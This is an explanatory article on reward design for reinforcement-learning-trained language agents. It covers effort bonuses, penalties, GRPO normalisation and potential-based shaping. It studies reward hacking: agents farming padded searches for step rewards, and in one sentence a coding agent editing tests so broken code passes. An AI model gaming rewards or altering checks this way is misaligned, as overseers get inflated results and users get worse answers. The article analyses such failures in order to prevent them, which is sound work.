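# Rewarding results or rewarding effort: how AI agents learn to farm cheap intermediate steps

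## Rewards for results, for steps and for effort

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns what happened into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely. AI developers use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, searching the web, running code or calling other software tools. The designer can reward the final result, intermediate steps or both, and can also deduct reward for the effort the agent spends. The choice matters because training reinforces whatever raises the total reward, and some intermediate steps take very little effort to produce.

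The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing its next action. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at a task: every step, tool call and result up to the final answer. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, writes the total reward for a trajectory of T steps as a plain sum:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

Training adjusts the agent to raise the expected value of G, the sum of its rewards. Most of the disagreement over agent rewards is about which rewards before the last one should be nonzero.

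### One question, three attempts

A *search agent* is a language model that issues queries, reads the results and then answers. For example, it might be asked in which city the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The architect, Jørn Utzon, was born in Copenhagen but grew up in Aalborg, so the agent could easily answer Aalborg by mistake.

Suppose the agent makes three attempts. In the first, it searches for the architect's name, searches for his biography, and answers "Copenhagen". In the second, it finds the same biography, rephrases the query four more times, and answers "Aalborg". In the third, it guesses "Oslo" without searching. The table shows the total for each attempt under each of five rewards. The amounts are invented.

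| Reward | 2 searches, right | 6 searches, wrong | 0 searches, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for finding the biography | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.3 per search instead | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus 0.1 per search | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| The same, but the deduction counts only if the answer is right | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. The second row adds a *step reward*, given for something the agent did before the final result, in this case retrieving a useful document. The third row adds an *effort bonus*, a step reward that grows with the amount of activity, regardless of what that activity achieves. The fourth has an *effort penalty*, a deduction that grows with the number of calls, steps or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).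 The bottom row is a *gated reward*, in which the bonus or penalty counts only when the final answer is correct.

Under an effort bonus of *b* per search, a wrong answer after six searches scores higher than a right answer after two whenever 6*b* > 1 + 2*b*, that is, whenever *b* is above 0.25. With a smaller bonus, the wrong answer can still score higher, but it takes more searches (23 at a bonus of 0.05). The effort penalty, oddly, ranks the blind guess above the attempt that at least found the right page.

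One long, wrong attempt doesn't show that an agent is *farming*, which means producing rewarded intermediate steps for their own sake, without progress on the task. The agent may have got lost. A policy drifts into farming when training leads it to search more because searches are rewarded. Farming is one form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing its purpose. A coding agent that edits the tests so that its broken program passes is also reward hacking, but it is not farming. The textbook chapter illustrates the risk of farming with chess, saying that a designer should reward the agent only for winning, because an agent also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

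### Activity, quality and cost

Discussions of agent training often run together three practices that have little in common except that each looks at something other than the answer.

One is paying for the amount of activity. ReZero is a search agent whose designers wanted it to try again after a failed search. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give its retry reward as

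$$r = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$$

with one term for each retry, on condition that the output is in a valid format. If the discount γ is 0.5, the first retry earns 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25, and no number of retries earns 2 in all. That puts a ceiling on the payment, but nothing in the term depends on whether a retry found anything or on whether the answer was right. It is an effort bonus. The survey nonetheless files it under outcome rewards, so a published label is not a safe guide to what a reward actually pays for.

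Rewarding a step for its judged quality is different from giving a bonus for effort. A *process reward model* is a trained model that scores each reasoning step or action. AgentPRM, as *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes it, evaluates an agent's actions by their promise and their progress toward the goal. A good process reward model would give the fourth rephrasing of the same query a score close to zero. A simple rule can also check some kinds of quality. For example, the search agent AutoRefine earns a reward when the notes it distils from its search results contain the correct answer. But if the designer adds up positive scores over a trajectory, the total can still favour more steps over better ones. Ten mediocre steps at 0.2 each add up to 2.0, while two excellent steps at 0.9 each add up to only 1.8.

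Some rewards penalize activity. The textbook's example is a robot in a maze that loses one point for every time step before it escapes. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, deduct about 0.01 from a small agent's reward for each further candidate tool it examines before it settles on a shortlist. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes length. There is no deduction up to 16,384 tokens, and beyond that it rises linearly to a full point at 20,480. A correct answer earns +1, so one of 18,432 tokens, halfway along the slope, scores 0.5. The search agent IKEA is rewarded for searching less only when its answer is correct, through a bonus that shrinks as the number of searches approaches a fixed budget.

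Designers mix these kinds of reward freely. Lin and colleagues describe StepSearch, which rewards each retrieval for the new information it brings and penalizes redundancy. They also describe MAO-ARAG, which scores the final answer, then subtracts a weighted cost and a penalty for bad formatting. Two systems with "multi-part rewards" can therefore push their agents in opposite directions.

### Why designers pay for steps

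Despite the warning about chess, people reward steps because a win-or-lose signal is hard to learn from when the game is long, and agents' tasks have become very long.

An outcome reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is a single number given only at the end of a task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a language model solving a mathematics problem produces from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens before it receives the reward. An agent working with tools takes 10 to over 100 turns and routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for fixing software bugs, the average was about 64 turns. Lin and colleagues report that outcome signals are often too sparse to guide learning in long searches. *CARL* (2025) argues that agents in general increasingly need rewards for individual steps in long multi-step tasks.

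Sparsity is a problem because a single number doesn't show which actions training should change. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is the *credit assignment problem*. In the typical failure Zhang describes, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct moves afterwards, and all of them receive the same penalty. Repantis and colleagues point out that when a search agent's final answer is wrong, it is often unclear whether the search failed to find the evidence or the model failed to use it. In the Utzon example, the search brought up the biography and the model failed to use it, but an outcome reward of zero penalizes both the search and the reading.

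It is possible to say exactly what credit means. Zhang defines the credit of an action as a difference between two expected final rewards, with everything before the action held the same:

$$\Delta = E[R \mid \text{the action taken}] - E[R \mid \text{an alternative action}]$$

Suppose an agent reaches the right answer 90% of the time if it searches for the biography, and 30% of the time if it repeats its previous query at the same point. The biography search then has a credit of 0.6 relative to the repeat. This figure depends on which alternative the search is compared with and on how the agent continues afterwards.

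Measuring an action's credit is harder. Ideally, one returns the task to the same point and runs it both with and without the action. Records of past attempts are a poor substitute, and Zhang proves that they can fail to show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent searches on half its questions, answers the rest from memory, and is always right, while nothing in the text distinguishes the two sets of questions. The same transcripts fit two cases. In one, searching would have worked on every question and memory only where the agent used it, so searching has a credit of +½. In the other, memory would have worked on every question and searching only where the agent used it, so searching has a credit of −½.

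Much research has tried to assign credit to individual steps using only the outcome. Zhang's survey counts 69 relevant papers up to July 2026. *VICT* (2026) reviews several approaches, including comparing actions taken from the same state and branching several continuations from a shared beginning. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) instead trains a model to predict, from each partial trajectory, whether the attempt will succeed. These methods redistribute the outcome reward without changing the goal. However, branching requires extra attempts, it may not be possible to return a live website to an earlier state, and a predictor can be wrong.

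The shortcut is to reward steps directly, with the designer deciding in advance that a relevant document or a well-formed query is worth something. The usual reason for doing this is that training on hard tasks may never get started without some reward along the way, though some researchers also want humans or models to judge the steps for safety reasons. Some step rewards provably leave the best strategy unchanged.

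### GRPO, and the group that teaches nothing

The arithmetic of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, shows how this happens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, and developers of search agents have also adopted it. Older methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead has the agent attempt the same task several times and grades each attempt against the others.

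If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and std(*r*) is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. A positive advantage means the attempt beat the group's average, and the update makes its tokens more likely. A negative one makes them less likely. In the basic version every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so GRPO with an outcome reward makes no effort to assign credit within a trajectory.

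DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 attempts per question and DAPO used 16, while *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) runs GRPO with eight. If one of eight attempts at a hard question succeeds, and the outcome reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so the policy moves toward whatever the successful attempt did.

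If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. All eight advantages are therefore exactly 0, and an attempt that found the biography but misread it gets the same advantage as a blind guess. Many versions of GRPO also include a term that keeps the policy near an earlier copy of itself, but that term carries no information about the task. The advantages are also all 0 when all eight attempts succeed, so *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and samples more questions.

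All-failure groups are common on hard questions, where the agent most needs to learn. An agent that solves a question 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At a 1% success rate, that probability rises to 92%, and even 64 attempts would all fail about half the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's filter because, with a fixed group size, it is most likely to remove the hardest questions from training.

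A step reward breaks the tie. If one of the eight failures earned 0.5 for retrieving the biography, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer got in the earlier group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so in a group with no successes, a bonus of 0.01 has almost the same effect as a bonus of 0.5. The effect weakens only when the bonus is so small that the constant in the denominator outweighs the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, notes more generally that groups with little variation in correctness produce larger advantages.

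Because of this, even a small effort bonus can have a large effect. A bonus of 0.01 per search is tiny beside a full point for the right answer, but in a group of eight failures it is the only part of the reward that varies. If seven attempts searched twice and one searched six times, the one with six searches gets the full +2.65 advantage. An effort penalty instead favours whichever failed attempt did least. A gated reward avoids both distortions, but a group of only failures still provides no training signal.

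A step reward does not necessarily solve credit assignment either. If the designer adds it to the trajectory's total, GRPO still gives every token the same advantage, including those in the useless queries. DeepSeekMath also describes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores each step. The method normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Tokens in a bad late step can therefore get a different advantage from tokens in a good early one.

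### Kinds of evidence

Mathematics can partly answer whether agents farm easy intermediate steps and what prevents it. A proof can show, under stated assumptions, whether a given reward changes which policy is best. But it doesn't show that a real training run will reach that policy, because training stops long before perfection.

Controlled training experiments come closest to showing whether a reward causes an agent's behavior. Researchers train the same model on the same tasks, change only the reward, and compare what the agents do. The results hold for the models, tasks and bonus sizes tested, but they aren't enough on their own to show that much larger systems would behave the same way.

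Developers' reports on their own products cover systems in real use. They are better evidence that a problem occurred than of how often it does, because developers choose what to disclose and seldom include a comparison run with a different reward. Outsiders can also test a finished model and count its redundant searches or needless tool calls. These tests can measure the behaviour well, but unless the developer has published the training reward, they cannot show that the reward caused it, because imitation data or prompt instructions could produce the same habit.

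## Theory: when paying for steps changes the best strategy

A small example with invented numbers shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose a search agent answers correctly 70% of the time if it runs three useful searches and reads the results, and 30% of the time if it answers from memory. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The agent can also run empty searches, such as repeating a query, which don't change its chance of being right. The system allows thirty searches per question.

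Under an outcome reward alone, an agent earns 0.7 on average by making three useful searches and 0.3 by answering from memory, so the best strategy is to search. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 per search to make the agent more persistent. The agent then earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 for the three useful searches, but 3.0 for thirty empty ones, even if it never gives an answer. The table shows the average reward for these and other strategies under the bonus and two alternatives.

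| Strategy | Bonus of 0.1 per search | 1 + 0.1 per search, only if right | Charge of 0.1 per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 useful searches, then answer | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.4 |
| 3 useful and 27 empty searches, then answer | 3.7 | 2.8 | −2.3 |
| 30 empty searches, then answer from memory | 3.3 | 1.2 | −2.7 |
| 30 empty searches, no answer | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The best strategy under the bonus is to do the honest work, because the agent still gains by being right, and then add 27 empty searches.

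But this assumes there is room for both. Suppose tokens are limited, and a useful search takes as many tokens as five empty ones because the agent has to read the results. Three useful searches then leave room for only fifteen empty ones, and the total is 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5. Thirty empty searches and an answer from memory still earn 3.3, so the best strategy is now to do no research. Research adds 0.4 to the expected outcome but displaces twelve rewarded searches, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus per search is below 0.4/12, or about 0.033.

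Giving the bonus only for right answers stops rewarding failure but still rewards padding. Suppose a right answer earns 1 plus 0.1 per search and a wrong one earns nothing. Thirty empty searches without an answer then earn 0, and honest work earns 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91. But the same work padded to thirty searches earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and even thirty empty searches followed by an answer from memory earn 1.2. The shrinking bonus of the search agent IKEA avoids rewarding padding.

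Capping the bonus also helps. If the designer rewards at most three searches, honest work earns 1.0, and no other strategy in the table earns more. This works because the designer happened to know that three searches were enough. But on an easy question that the agent gets right from memory 95% of the time, the same capped bonus lets it earn 1.25 by making three pointless searches before answering, compared with 0.95 for answering directly.

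### When a charge stops useful searching

With a charge of *c* per search instead of a bonus, farming disappears, but so may the useful searches. Searching beats answering from memory when

$$0.7 - 3c > 0.3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c < \frac{0.4}{3} \approx 0.13$$

At a charge of 0.10, searching earns 0.40 and answering from memory earns 0.30. At 0.15, searching earns only 0.25, so an agent that maximizes its reward stops searching and its accuracy drops from 70% to 30%. If the charge applies only to right answers, searching earns more when 0.7(1 − 3*c*) > 0.3, which raises the charge at which the agent stops searching to about 0.19.

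The break-even charge per search equals the gain in the chance of being right divided by the number of searches needed. It varies a lot between questions. If the agent has a 65% chance of being right from memory, three searches that raise it to 70% are worthwhile only if the charge is below 0.017. If the chance from memory is 5%, the break-even charge is 0.22. A question that needs twelve searches for the original gain of 0.4 has a break-even charge of 0.033, so a charge of 0.05 would stop the agent from researching it.

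That might be the right result. If a search really costs a twentieth of what a correct answer is worth, twelve searches cost 0.6 and bring in 0.4. But designers often set the penalty to discourage waste on easy questions, and it then also applies to hard ones, where someone may badly want the answer.

Making sure that right answers always score higher than wrong ones does not solve this. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can crop and zoom. They subtract 0.05 from the score for each call that fails their test of usefulness, and allow up to six calls. They prove that if the penalty times the maximum number of calls is below 1, every correct attempt scores higher than every wrong one. Their product is 0.3. In the invented task, a penalty of 0.2 with a limit of three searches also meets this condition (the product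 is 0.6), but three useful searches then earn 0.1 on average, while answering from memory earns 0.3. The condition only compares the scores of finished attempts, and whether to search depends on how much searching improves the odds of a right answer.

Training can also fail to discover searches that are worthwhile despite the penalty. Suppose the three searches help only when done together, so a single search leaves the agent's accuracy at 30%. An agent that answers from memory and occasionally tries a single search loses *c* each time it searches. It has to try all three to discover that searching raises its reward.

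### Step rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards leave the best strategy unchanged whatever the task. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, starts with a *state*, which is the agent's situation at a given moment. For a language agent it can be the whole transcript so far. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which typically stands for how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

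$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, as in the plain sums used so far, the extra reward is the change in potential. An agent that moves to a more promising state gains reward, then loses the same amount if it moves back.

Over three steps without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

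Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum "telescopes" to its two ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the same cancellation with discounting, for an attempt of N steps. If U is the original total, the shaped total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a given question, because the agent has not done anything yet. If the designer also sets the final potential to zero, shaping changes every attempt's total reward by exactly −Φ(s₀), so the strategy that earned the most before shaping still earns the most.

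This is also why, without discounting, an agent that leaves a state and comes back to it collects a total step reward of Φ(*s*) − Φ(*s*) = 0. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem (Klassen, 2016), illustrates this with a simplified version of an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any move that doesn't reach it gives −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The agent can then move back and forth indefinitely, gaining 1 per round trip without ever reaching the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 from each position to the next, a move forward still gives 2, but a move back gives −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without step rewards.

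The statement needs more care when rewards are discounted. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual moves around a loop can still carry positive extra rewards, although the total over the whole attempt stays fixed.

Even the effort bonus from the invented task fits this scheme, with one change. Let the potential be 0.1 times the number of searches so far. Each search then earns 0.1, exactly as before. At the end the potential drops to zero, and the agent gives back 0.1 for every search it made. Thirty empty searches earn 3.0 along the way and lose 3.0 on the last step. The only difference between this harmless reward and the one that made farming pay is the repayment. (A potential may count past searches in this way, because the guarantee still holds when it depends on the agent's whole history, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping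 to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows.)

The agent's chance of eventually being right is a better potential than the number of searches, which is a poor choice. In the invented task, this chance is 0.3 at the start, assuming the agent would otherwise answer from memory, and 0.7 after the three useful searches. The searches together then earn 0.4, and repeating a query earns nothing. A right answer at the end earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and a wrong one earns −0.7. The totals are 0.7 for a success and −0.3 for a failure, which are the original 1 and 0, each lowered by 0.3. But the failed attempt now contains a positive reward for the searches and a negative one for the answer, information that was missing from the Utzon example, where the agent found the right biography and misread it.

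### What the theorem needs and what it leaves open

The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of action values. Write Q(*s*, *a*) for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then continues in the best way. Shaping changes this to

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

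The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. A similar identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward for moves between states does not have the potential form, there are tasks in which it makes a worse policy score highest. But it doesn't do so in every task. The bonus capped at three searches does not have the potential form, and it did no harm in the invented task but did harm on the easy question. A designer can still use some other step reward, but has to check it against the actual tasks.

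The guarantee also depends on how attempts end. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 and the other worth 100, and a badly chosen potential of 1000 for the worthless ending and 10 for the good one. Entering the worthless ending then earns 1000γ, and entering the good one earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent does better with the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops fixes this. Skipping the extra reward on the last move, which Grześ had suggested in earlier work, only shifts the problem to the state before it.

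For language agents, the practical danger is the turn limit. An attempt can end because the agent answered or because it ran out of turns or tokens, and the repayment has to happen in both cases. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explicitly includes such cut-offs. If a developer applies the repayment only when the agent answers, an agent that searches until the system stops it keeps all of its 3.0, so farming is worthwhile again.

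The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent will learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep running estimates of action values, shaping has the same effect as changing their initial estimates. It can therefore slow learning as well as speed it up. Müller and Kudenko tested the supposedly ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid that an agent had to cross. When the agent's initial estimates were 0 or 0.01, it learned quickly. When they were −1 or 1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Müller and Kudenko also show that, with discounting and a positive potential, very small improvements earn a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, this happens for any increase in potential below about 0.005.

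A more basic problem with the ideal potential is that computing it requires knowing how to solve the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, which improves during training. They report faster learning on a suite of Atari games, though they chose the best shaping strength for each game. For language agents, the equivalent would be a model that predicts success from a partial transcript.

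A bigger limitation for search agents is that potential-based shaping can have no effect under GRPO. If the designer adds the shaping rewards to each attempt's total, every total changes by the same −Φ(s₀), and GRPO removes this change when it subtracts the group's average. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when a task only rewards reaching a goal and the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return. Eight failed attempts at a hard question therefore still tie, which step rewards were supposed to prevent. The paper gives up the zero final potential, and with it the guarantee, to speed up learning.

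So to benefit from safe shaping, the training method has to credit steps separately. DeepSeekMath's per-step version of GRPO does that, but it first subtracts an average from the step scores. Attempts with more steps have the average subtracted more times, so the rewards no longer cancel and the theorem no longer applies.

### How GRPO magnifies a small charge

GRPO magnifies a small penalty much as it magnifies a small bonus in a group of failed attempts. Papers on shortening a model's reasoning commonly add a length penalty to the correctness reward and use GRPO to train on the sum, as *DLER* (2025) describes. The designer keeps the penalty small, hoping it will only break ties.

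Suppose four attempts are all correct and use 2, 3, 4 and 5 calls. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the rewards are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.965 and a standard deviation of about 0.0112. With a penalty of 0.1, the rewards are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each reward is now ten times further from the mean, but the standard deviation is also ten times larger, so dividing by it gives the same advantages.

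| Calls | Reward at 0.01 per call | Reward at 0.1 per call | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −1.34 |

In general, if every attempt in a group is correct and attempt *i* uses *n*ᵢ calls, the charge *c* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{-c\,(n_i - \bar{n})}{c \cdot \text{std}(n)} = -\frac{n_i - \bar{n}}{\text{std}(n)}$$

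Peng and colleagues prove this for calls to an image tool, and Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *APR* for a penalty on redundant reasoning. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per group, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. The shorter attempt gets +1 and the longer one −1, whether they differ by one call or by thirty.

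The per-call penalty separates correct attempts much less when the group also contains wrong ones. Suppose two attempts are correct, with 2 and 5 calls, and two are wrong, with 3 and 4. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the correct attempts get advantages of about 1.03 and 0.97, a gap of 0.06. In the all-correct group, the gap between the attempts with 2 and 5 calls was 2.68, about 45 times as large.

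The pressure to make fewer calls therefore grows as the agent improves. An agent that is right half the time gets all eight attempts right in only one of every 256 groups on average. At 90% accuracy, it does so in 43% of groups, and in those groups training rewards only making fewer calls. The five-call attempt in the table was correct, but its advantage of −1.34 is not far from the −1.73 that a wrong answer gets when the other three are right.

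Correct attempts can get negative advantages even when not every attempt in the group is correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) discusses groups in which 15 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward for correctness is then 0.9375, so a correct attempt starts only 0.0625 above the mean. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, it falls below the mean if it makes two more calls than the group's average.

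How much this matters over a whole training run is less clear. When Peng and colleagues put their whole reward through ordinary GRPO, the model made only 0.78 calls per question on one benchmark and averaged 64.5% over seven, slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Their own method gave 1.78 calls and 76.1%, but it also put a floor under the standard deviation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how it handled the charge. Chang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO at penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per redundant token. The lower penalty gave 4.0% more accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length, so the size of the penalty still had some effect, as expected if many groups contained both right and wrong answers.

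Dividing by the standard deviation is not always harmful. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several ways of normalising rewards on school mathematics problems, using a model with a billion parameters, and found little difference over 80 training steps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. But when the rewards were noisy, closely spaced scores from a trained reward model, it found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of the outputs. Penalties for calls can cause the same problem, because if one attempt happens to use an extra call, the division turns that accident into a strong training signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

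### Keeping the charge at its intended size

The most direct remedy is to leave the charge out of the division. Peng and colleagues split the reward into an outcome O and a price P, and compute the advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{O_i - \bar{O}}{\max(\text{std}(O),\, 0.15)} + (P_i - \bar{P})$$

For the four correct attempts above, a charge of 0.01 now gives advantages of ±0.015 and ±0.005, and a charge of 0.1 gives advantages ten times as large. When every attempt in the group fails, they set the charge term to zero so that the agent doesn't learn to reduce the charge while still failing.

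A simpler option is not to divide at all, as in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, but this can backfire. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, averaged over five runs, and accuracy was slightly lower.

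*GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them up. This stops one reward from dominating another, but it does not by itself preserve the size of a penalty. The call counts above would give ±1.34 and ±0.45 whatever the penalty per call, so the designer would need to apply a weight after normalising.

Chang and colleagues instead use DAPO's filter, which drops unanimous groups. This avoids the cancellation, but the agent also gets no signal about effort from questions it has mastered, where saving effort is safest. They report that DAPO shortened outputs as much in 50 training steps as GRPO did in 600, but they attribute this to DAPO's separate penalty on overlong answers, so it is weak evidence for the filter.

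*SmartThinker* (2026) adjusts the penalty for each group so that no correct attempt gets a negative advantage. The longest correct attempt's penalty can exceed the group's average by at most the group's error rate, which is 0.0625 if 1 attempt in 16 fails. As the error rate approaches zero, so does this limit, and the penalty fades out where ordinary GRPO would magnify it most.

### Paying workers for what an employer can measure

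Economists studied a very similar problem long before anyone trained language agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills that the tests measure. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may neglect quality if the employer can count the output but not easily judge how good it is. In the usual economic models of the time, workers chose only how hard to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also let them choose how to divide their attention between tasks, so paying more for one task can reduce the effort they put into another.

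Suppose there are two tasks, one that the employer measures perfectly and one that it cannot measure at all. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The formula therefore subtracts the value of the displaced work from the value of the extra measured work. In an invented example where B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and the ratio is 0.5, the best rate is zero, even though the task is useful and perfectly measured. If the ratio is 0.8, the best rate is −0.6, so the employer should charge the worker for a useful activity. The same was true of the search agent with a token limit, because each useful search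 displaced five paid ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which the best contract is a fixed wage. A client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not how carefully the contractor works. If the job is worthless without care and the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality draws all effort away from care. The result holds only if contractors will do some work for a fixed wage and divide their effort as the client asks. A fixed wage has no real equivalent in reinforcement learning, because under a constant reward all GRPO advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing. The closest equivalent would be to leave searching unrewarded and rely on the model's habits from earlier training.

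Noise pushes in the other direction. When the tasks don't interfere with each other, the model's best rate of pay is

$$\alpha = \frac{B}{1 + r\,C''\sigma^2}$$

where B is the value of a little more effort, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, r is the worker's aversion to risk and C″ is how steeply the cost of effort rises. If B and *r* × C″ are both 1, the rate is 1 for a perfect measure, 0.5 when the variance is 1, and 0.2 when it is 4. When the result depends heavily on luck, then, an employer should tie less pay to it. But that weakens the incentive to work, so there is a reason to encourage the inputs directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite an argument for subsidizing fire extinguishers, on the grounds that people with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires.

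The analogy is loose here because a training algorithm has no aversion to risk. Noise instead means it needs more attempts. Suppose one attempt makes three useful searches and another answers from memory, with invented chances of 70% and 30% of being correct. The outcome reward is higher for the searching attempt in 49% of such pairs, higher for the memory attempt in 9%, and tied in the rest. On a harder question, where searching raises the chance from 10% to 12%, the searching attempt gets the higher reward in 10.8% of pairs and the memory attempt in 8.8%, so telling the two apart would take a great many attempts. A step reward for finding a relevant document would be higher for the useful search every time.

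The fire extinguisher example also suggests why this argument doesn't justify the effort bonus. A household that gets a subsidy still pays part of the price, so it has little reason to buy thirty extinguishers. An agent that gets a bonus of 0.1 per search gives up nothing to search, so each search raises its reward by the full 0.1. If an employer cannot measure quality, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend restricting the activities that compete with it. For a search agent, that could mean blocking repeated queries or setting a low limit on the number of searches.

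## Experiments that pay for each step: small simulations and mathematical reasoning

Researchers encountered farming a year before Ng and colleagues published the theorem on safe step rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that can barely balance will almost never reach a goal that far away by accident, so in their first experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage Klassen quotes from the paper.

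Circling earned a reward because only movement towards the goal counted. When the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer and then takes it 100 metres further away. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, ten laps would earn as much as riding to the goal. But ten laps are about 3.1 km of riding, so a straight ride earns roughly three times as much per metre. Circling earns more in total only because it can continue long after a direct ride would have ended. Training may also have settled on circles simply because the agent found them early and they earned something.

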